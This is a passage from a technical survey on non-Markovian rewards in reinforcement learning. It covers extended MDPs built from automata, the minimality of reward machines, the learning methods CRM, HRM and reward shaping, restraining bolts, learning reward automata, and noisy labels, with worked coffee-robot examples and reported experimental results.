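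An optimal policy ρ′ for the extended MDP can therefore be used in the original process. The agent runs the automata as it acts and, after each history, takes the action ρ′(q₁, …, qₘ, s). The policy's value stays the same because, as Thiébaux and colleagues state, the possible histories of the two processes correspond one to one and earn equal rewards. No other policy can do better, even one that uses the entire history, because it would have the same value in the extended MDP, where some policy that depends only on the current extended state is optimal.

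### Solving the coffee robot

The strict coffee formula has three automaton states and the process has three observations, so the extended MDP has nine states. The automaton has not yet read the current observation. On the trace (nothing, wait), (request, bring), (nothing, bring), (coffee, wait), the extended states are

(no request pending, nothing), (no request pending, request), (request pending, nothing), (request pending, coffee).

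At the fourth step the automaton reads "coffee", moves to "just served" and triggers the reward of 1.

To solve the MDP, let N be the value of seeing "nothing" with no request pending, and P the value of seeing "nothing" with one pending. A request in view is also worth P, because the automaton is about to record it. If the robot waits when no request is pending and brings coffee when one is, then with a discount factor of 0.9

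- N = 0.45P + 0.45N
- P = 0.45(1 + N) + 0.45P

The first equation gives N = (9/11)P and the second gives P = (9/11)(1 + N). Together they give N = 81/40 = 2.025 and P = 99/40 = 2.475. Bringing coffee with no request pending would be worth only 0.9N, or about 1.82, and waiting with a request pending only 0.9P, or about 2.23. The policy therefore satisfies Bellman's equation and is optimal. The values and best actions for all nine states are:

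| Automaton state | Nothing | Request | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request pending | 2.025, wait | 2.475, bring | 2.025, wait |
| Request pending | 2.475, bring | 2.475, bring | 3.025, wait |
| Just served | 2.025, wait | 2.475, bring | 2.025, wait |

From the start, the best deterministic policy that sees only the current observation earns 69% as much as this one.

### Is the result as small as possible?

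According to Brafman and colleagues, the extended MDP is minimal if every automaton is minimal. Their proof starts with two equivalent combinations of automaton states, meaning that each formula is accepted in both or in neither, now and after any continuation. For each i, the i-th components must then be equivalent states of automaton i. A minimal automaton has no two distinct equivalent states, so the two combinations are identical.

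This argument proves a result about the combined automaton, provided that the accepting states of each formula are kept distinct, as the paper says. But it does not show that the extended MDP is the smallest possible, because it uses neither the size nor the timing of the rewards. The paper does not test the theorem on an example, but its definitions give counterexamples.

The DFA for the coffee robot has one more state than the equivalent Markovian process needs. The DFA must separate "no request pending" from "just served" because only "just served" is accepting. But the agent receives the reward on the transition into "just served", so afterwards the two states have identical futures. Their rows in the table are the same because, from either state, a request leads to "request pending", anything else leads to "no request pending", and neither move earns a reward. Merging them leaves two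 automaton states and six extended states, which is how a reward machine, with rewards on its transitions, would represent the task.

The two extended states in which a request is in view can also merge, because it makes no difference there whether an earlier request was already pending. This leaves five states, which no longer have the form Q × S to which Brafman and colleagues restrict themselves. The $FLTL translation of Thiébaux and colleagues produces exactly these five states.

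The difference grows with the number of formulas. If ten people can each request and receive coffee independently, ten three-state automata have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of states, while the ten merged two-state automata have 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

States can also be merged when different rewards add up to the same total. Suppose the strict coffee formula and its negation each earn a reward of 1. Exactly one of them holds at every step, so the agent always receives 1 and needs no memory, and the original three states are enough. But the construction gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states, only nine of which can occur, because both automata read the same history. Those nine cannot be merged under the theorem, which keeps the two formulas' accepting states distinct. Thiébaux and colleagues had already noticed that comparing reward specifications can require arithmetic as well as logic. For example, giving 3 for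 p and 2 for q is the same as giving 5 when both hold, 3 when only p holds and 2 when only q holds.

The example also limits the compositionality claim that a minimal extended MDP stays minimal when the designer adds a formula with a minimal automaton. This fails when the new formula is the negation of an existing one. Being able to add one automaton at a time is still useful in practice. In the 2017 preprint, Brafman and colleagues add that a compact description of the original MDP stays compact, with one extra component per formula. However, a solver that lists states explicitly still has to handle all the combinations. For this reason, Lenaers and van Otterlo (2021), who built a tool chain for LDLf rewards, warn in *Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds* that the extended MDP does not necessarily scale well.

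### Building states during the search

For heuristic search, which creates states only as it reaches them, Brafman and colleagues offer three ways to supply the automaton part of each new state:

- Apply ∂ directly to the current formulas. This needs no preparation, but the search may treat equivalent formulas as different states, like the two versions of the waiting formula above.
- Build and minimise each automaton before the search, then look up its transitions.
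- Use an algorithm by David Lee and Mihalis Yannakakis that generates the minimal automaton during the search, in time quadratic in its size.

Brafman and colleagues find it attractive to build the automata in advance because reward formulas are usually much smaller than the MDP. This seems the best default as long as each formula compiles. Direct progression is more useful for a formula like "g held exactly ten steps ago" if the search will visit only a few of its automaton's 2,048 states. Synthesis tools also benefit from building automata gradually. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (Alon, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top-ranked LTLf tool in a 2025 competition builds the automaton while it solves the game.

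None of this gives the method of Brafman and colleagues the blind minimality of the $FLTL translation, which rules out equivalent extended states. The 2017 preprint claimed blind minimality but described it as little more than never generating unreachable states. Lenaers and van Otterlo similarly call their extended MDP minimal because it contains only reachable states. Containing only reachable states is a weaker property, since two reachable states can still be equivalent.

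The 2018 paper explains why its authors withdrew the claim. If the original process has only one state, blind minimality amounts to generating minimal automata by progression. The authors knew of no general method for doing this in linear time, which they took as a hint that the earlier guarantee covers a rather limited set of formulas.

The 2006 guarantee of blind minimality by Thiébaux and colleagues depends on treating two extended states as equal when their progressed formulas are logically equivalent, even if the formulas are written differently. Checking this is at least as hard as theorem proving for LTL, so their software uses quick simplification rules instead. In principle, it therefore only approximates blind minimality, though they found this good enough in practice.

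## Reward machines and learning from automaton-based rewards

Planning methods solve the extended MDP using its known transition probabilities. A reinforcement learning agent does not have these probabilities, so it has to find a good policy by acting and observing the results. It can still use the automata by running them as it acts, adding their states to its observations and applying a standard learning algorithm.

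In July 2018, three months after Brafman and colleagues published their method, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues proposed, in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, giving the learning agent the whole reward automaton. Learning algorithms usually treat the reward function as a black box. But somebody programmed that function, so there is little reason to hide it, and an agent that can see its structure may need less experience to learn.

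### The reward machine and its labels

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, give a slightly simplified definition. A reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩, where

- U is a finite set of states and u₀ is the initial one;
- F is a set of terminal states, which end the task;
- δᵤ(u, σ) is the next state when the machine is in u and reads σ, the set of propositions that are currently true;
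- δᵣ(u) is the reward function that applies while the machine is in u.

The reward function assigns a number to each experience (s, a, s′), which consists of a state, an action and the resulting state. In a *simple* reward machine, δᵣ(u, σ) is just a number attached to a transition. The sets σ come from a labelling function L, which maps each experience to the propositions it makes true.

The coffee robot needs a simple reward machine with two states. A request moves the machine from "no request pending", where nothing earns a reward, to "request pending", where coffee earns a reward of 1 and moves the machine back. If L returns what the robot sees in s′, the robot earns this reward as soon as the coffee appears. This is one step earlier than in the extended MDP, where the automaton reads the coffee only together with the next action. The value from the start therefore rises from 2.025 to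 2.025/0.9 = 2.25, and the best policy stays the same.

A reward machine with one state can express any Markovian reward. With more states, it can express any reward that depends only on which of a finite set of regular expressions the history matches. Neither reward machines nor LDLf formulas can express a reward that depends on an unlimited count, such as the number of times the agent has visited a state.

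### From formulas to a machine

Designers can generate a reward machine from a list of formulas and their rewards instead of drawing it by hand. In *LTL and Beyond* (2019), Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues compile each formula into a DFA, then combine the DFAs using the same product and reward rule as in the extended MDP. They prove that the resulting machine gives the same reward as the formulas after every history. If the n automata have m₁, …, mₙ states, the machine has at most m₁ × … × mₙ states and 2ⁿ different outputs.

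The main difference from the extended MDP is that the reward machine is kept separate from the environment's states. A learning algorithm written for reward machines therefore works for any language that compiles to a DFA, which is why Camacho and colleagues call the reward machine a "lingua franca". The languages they list include LTLf, LDLf, PLTL, regular expressions and parts of the programming language Golog.

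They also say that their specifications can express richer properties than earlier ones because the formulas apply to labels of whole experiences. The gain is modest, because the reward in the model of Brafman and colleagues can also depend on the result of an action, but only one step later, since a history in that model ends with the agent's latest action.

Because a general reward machine outputs functions rather than numbers, it can also directly include quantities that no finite set of labels captures exactly. For example, the designer of a walking robot may want to subtract a penalty that grows with the force in its joints.

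### Four ways to learn

The simplest method is Q-learning on the product of environment and machine. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, u, a) of the total discounted reward that follows action a in environment state s and machine state u. After each experience it moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, u′, a′).

This treats the machine state as one more observation and makes no use of the machine's structure.

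*Counterfactual experiences* (CRM) use that structure. An action's effect on the world does not depend on the machine's state, so the agent can work out from a single experience what would have happened in every machine state. Suppose the coffee robot brings coffee that nobody requested. It earns 0, but it can compute from δᵤ and δᵣ that the same coffee would have earned 1 if a request had been pending, so it updates that estimate too. With all estimates at 0 and α = 0.5, the value of "bring" with a request pending rises to 0.5 before the robot has served anybody. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with these extra updates still converges to an optimal policy when the agent stores its estimates in a table and keeps trying every action in every state. Their 2018 algorithm, QRM, uses the same idea but keeps separate estimates for each machine state. The two algorithms are identical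 when they use tables, but with neural networks CRM trains one large network and QRM trains several small ones.

The *hierarchical* method (HRM) learns a small policy, called an option, for each pair of connected machine states. Each option is trained to cause the transition between its two states, and a higher-level policy chooses among the options. If the task is to deliver both coffee and mail, the higher-level policy learns which to fetch first, given the agent's current position. The method trains all options on every experience, so it learns quickly. But it can settle on a suboptimal policy because each option is trained only to cause its own transition. For example, the option for fetching coffee goes to the nearest coffee machine even if another is closer to the office.

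*Reward shaping* adds intermediate rewards. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, for any function Φ of the state. Camacho and colleagues compute Φ from the machine alone. They treat the agent as if it could choose which propositions come true at each step, compute the best achievable value v(u) of each machine state u, and set Φ = −v(u).

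Their example is a robot that must fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decoration. Delivery earns 1 and ends the task, and breaking a decoration ends it with nothing. With γ = 0.9, Φ is −0.9 before the robot has coffee, −1 while it carries coffee, and 0 in the terminal states. The rewards become:

| Machine state | What happens | Original reward | Added by shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
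| No coffee yet | Nothing relevant | 0 | 0.09 |
| No coffee yet | Picks up coffee | 0 | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Breaks a decoration | 0 | 0.9 |
| Carrying coffee | Nothing relevant | 0 | 0.1 |
| Carrying coffee | Reaches the office | 1 | 1 |
| Carrying coffee | Breaks a decoration | 0 | 1 |

Breaking a decoration now earns an immediate 0.9 or 1, but the optimal policy stays the same because the added terms cancel. Over a run that ends after T steps, their discounted sum is γᵀΦ(u_T) − Φ(u₀) = 0 + 0.9, whatever the robot did on the way. A robot that breaks a decoration at once collects 0.9 in total. One that picks up coffee at its third step and delivers it at its sixth also collects 0.9 from shaping, plus 0.9⁵ = 0.59 for the delivery. A robot that wanders for ever collects 0.09 per step, for a discounted total of 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9.

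The argument holds only if Φ is equal in all terminal states, so the designer cannot give the bad ending a worse potential. The minus sign is optional, however, because the theorem also holds with Φ = +v(u). Breaking a decoration would then bring an immediate penalty of 0.9 or 1. Camacho and colleagues chose the minus sign to encourage progress through the machine, although with it, picking up the coffee earns less at that moment than doing nothing.

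### What the experiments found

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared these methods in four simulated environments, using algorithms that were standard at the time. Their baseline was ordinary learning on the product, which also had access to the machine's state, so any advantage over it came from using the machine's structure.

In an office grid, the agent alternated between four tasks, such as delivering coffee or patrolling four locations without breaking decorations. Over 60 independent runs, CRM quickly learned to perform all four optimally and far outpaced the baseline. HRM learned faster at first but levelled off below the optimum. Shaping helped CRM and the baseline but hurt HRM. The methods ranked the same on ten crafting tasks in a grid modelled on Minecraft, with six runs on each of ten random maps, but the gaps were larger because rewards were rarer.

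The other two environments had continuous states and needed neural networks. In one, the agent had to touch moving coloured balls in a given order. CRM again did best, but shaping made every method worse when the agent learned ten tasks together. In 2019, Camacho and colleagues had similarly found, over 30 runs per environment, that shaping sped up learning in two grid worlds but gave no benefit with the coloured balls. Neither paper explains why shaping failed to help with the balls.

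The last environment was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. In one task, the robot earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points within 1,000 steps. Averaged over 20 runs, CRM reached about 9 laps and HRM about 6. The HRM robot ran at full speed up to each point and overshot, whereas the CRM robot learned to brake beforehand. The baseline was still no better than random after 30 million steps, which took more than three days to compute. A second task, designed to suit HRM, rewarded the robot only for reaching a distant point past four intermediate markers. HRM got there in fewer than 90 steps, while CRM took 120 in some runs and was unreliable. Counterfactual experiences help only if the agent sometimes happens to do what one stage of a task requires while pursuing another.

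CRM and HRM need less experience than the baseline but more computation. One office task took 2.5 seconds with the baseline, 11.9 with CRM and 16.1 with HRM. The gap is wider for the ten crafting tasks together, which took 1.3, 49 and 62 minutes, because CRM and HRM update their estimates for every machine state of every task. The extra computation is more worthwhile for a physical robot, where each trial is slow, than in a fast simulator.

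### Hidden goals and unknown rewards

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019), which Patrizi co-wrote, separates what the learner observes from what the formulas mention. The restraining bolt, named after the device that restricts droids in *Star Wars*, reads its own set of features, runs the automata, and sends the agent only the automata's current states and the rewards. For example, a robot serving at a party may observe only its own position and where people and drinks are, while the bolt tracks each guest's age and what they have received, and enforces a rule against serving alcohol to minors.

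By their main theorem, the agent can learn an optimal policy from its own features and the automaton states alone. The proof drops the bolt's features from the transition probabilities, which is valid only if those features add no information about what will happen next. This is a strong condition. For example, if guests changed seats at random, the value of offering a beer would depend on where the minors were sitting, which the robot could not tell.

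The method worked in the paper's tests, even where this condition fails. In the video game Breakout, the agent saw only the paddle and the ball, and the bolt rewarded it for clearing the columns of bricks from left to right. The unseen bricks affect where the ball goes next, yet agents learned the rule within five minutes if they could also shoot, and within an hour if they could not. In a simulated party with two guests, the robot learned in about a minute to serve each guest a drink and a snack. De Giacomo and colleagues set the time limits long enough for learning to succeed, so the results illustrate the method but don't measure its reliability. They also stress that the agent may break the rule during training and afterwards. The formula is only another source of reward, and it may be impossible to satisfy.

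Gaon and Brafman's agent learns the reward automaton from the rewards it receives, so nobody has to write the formula. One version uses Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, which relies on queries about whether particular histories earn the reward and whether a proposed automaton is correct. The agent answers the first kind of query by trying to reproduce the history, and the second by acting until the automaton's prediction is wrong. Another version uses EDSM, which arranges the recorded histories in a tree and merges states that the records do not distinguish. Gaon and Brafman prove that the L* version converges to an optimal policy if the underlying learning algorithm does and never stops exploring. Their implementation differs from the version in the proof because it records a history as unrewarded after a fixed number of failed attempts to reproduce it.

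In tests where the agent only had to choose among levers, it could reproduce any history at will, and L* did much better than EDSM with a reward for pulling lever 1 four times and then lever 3. In a 5 × 5 grid where moves went astray 40% of the time, L* made little progress on a reward for picking fruit after cleaning all the stains. EDSM, combined with the learning algorithm R-max, came close to the best policy after about 8 million steps. For a shorter pattern, two moves to the right followed by picking fruit, L* found the best policy and EDSM got stuck. Every version struggled with two rewards at once, because an agent that had found one tended to repeat it and explored too little to find the other. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) also uses L*, but to learn a reward machine instead of a DFA.

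### When the labels are wrong

All the learning results above for reward machines assume that the labelling function is correct. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic for many real-world problems and leave open what the machine should do when a detector may have failed.

In the coffee robot example, a faulty label can make a policy look better than it is. Suppose the detector mistakes an empty table for coffee 20% of the time. When this happens with a request pending, the machine gives a reward of 1 and returns to "no request pending", and the robot goes back to waiting while the person still has no coffee. The best policy for the machine does not change. Its value under the machine's rewards rises from 2.25 to 2.48, but its value under the intended reward falls to 2.06.

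One response is to do without a separate labelling function. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) put conditions on the raw state, such as 2 ≤ x < 3, directly on the machine's transitions. In office worlds with discrete and continuous positions, their method gave exactly the same results as QRM with correct labels when both used the same random seeds, as expected, because the conditions compute the same information as the labels.

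Their second algorithm also learns the machine. It starts with a single state, and whenever the machine predicts a wrong reward, a constraint solver finds a machine with as few states as possible that fits every run that exposed an error. With discrete positions the agent reached optimal performance. With continuous ones it performed well but not optimally, and in the machine that Krug and Neider examined, the learned boundaries were off by at most about 0.002. The approach suits states made of a few meaningful numbers much better than camera images, because "there is coffee on the table" does not correspond to a range of values for any pixel.

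For images, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, use a language model to write the machine from a task description and a vision-language model to supply the labels. Because the labels can be wrong, the agent tracks a probability for each machine state instead of a single current state. The update uses the measured error rates of each label and knowledge about the world, for instance that a locked drawer cannot open. The table gives success rates on four tasks with a simulated robot arm, averaged over five training runs:

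| Task | Labels taken at face value | Probabilities over machine states | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put cube in drawer | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Tracking probabilities eliminates the performance loss from label errors on three of the tasks, but not on the one that requires recognising a closed drawer and a closed window, which the vision model does least reliably. The knowledge about the world seems to be essential, since an earlier probabilistic method without it did no better than treating the labels as correct. Even rare errors can greatly reduce success. When Parac and colleagues flipped 2% of the labels in a simple grid world, success on a task with ordering rules fell from 0.99 to 0.55 with labels treated as correct, and from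 0.98 to 0.79 with probabilities.

Splitting the task into labels also worked better than asking the vision model about the task as a whole. When the model judged only whether the robot had completed the task, the success rate was 0.73 on one task and below 0.1 on the other three.

Parac and colleagues separately tested how well a language model writes reward machines. It produced a correct machine in 114 of 120 attempts, and the other six were malformed, an error that software can catch. However, the researchers trained the agents with machines written by experts, so they did not test the whole process of turning a sentence into a trained policy. Their method also needs some runs with correct labels to estimate the error rates.
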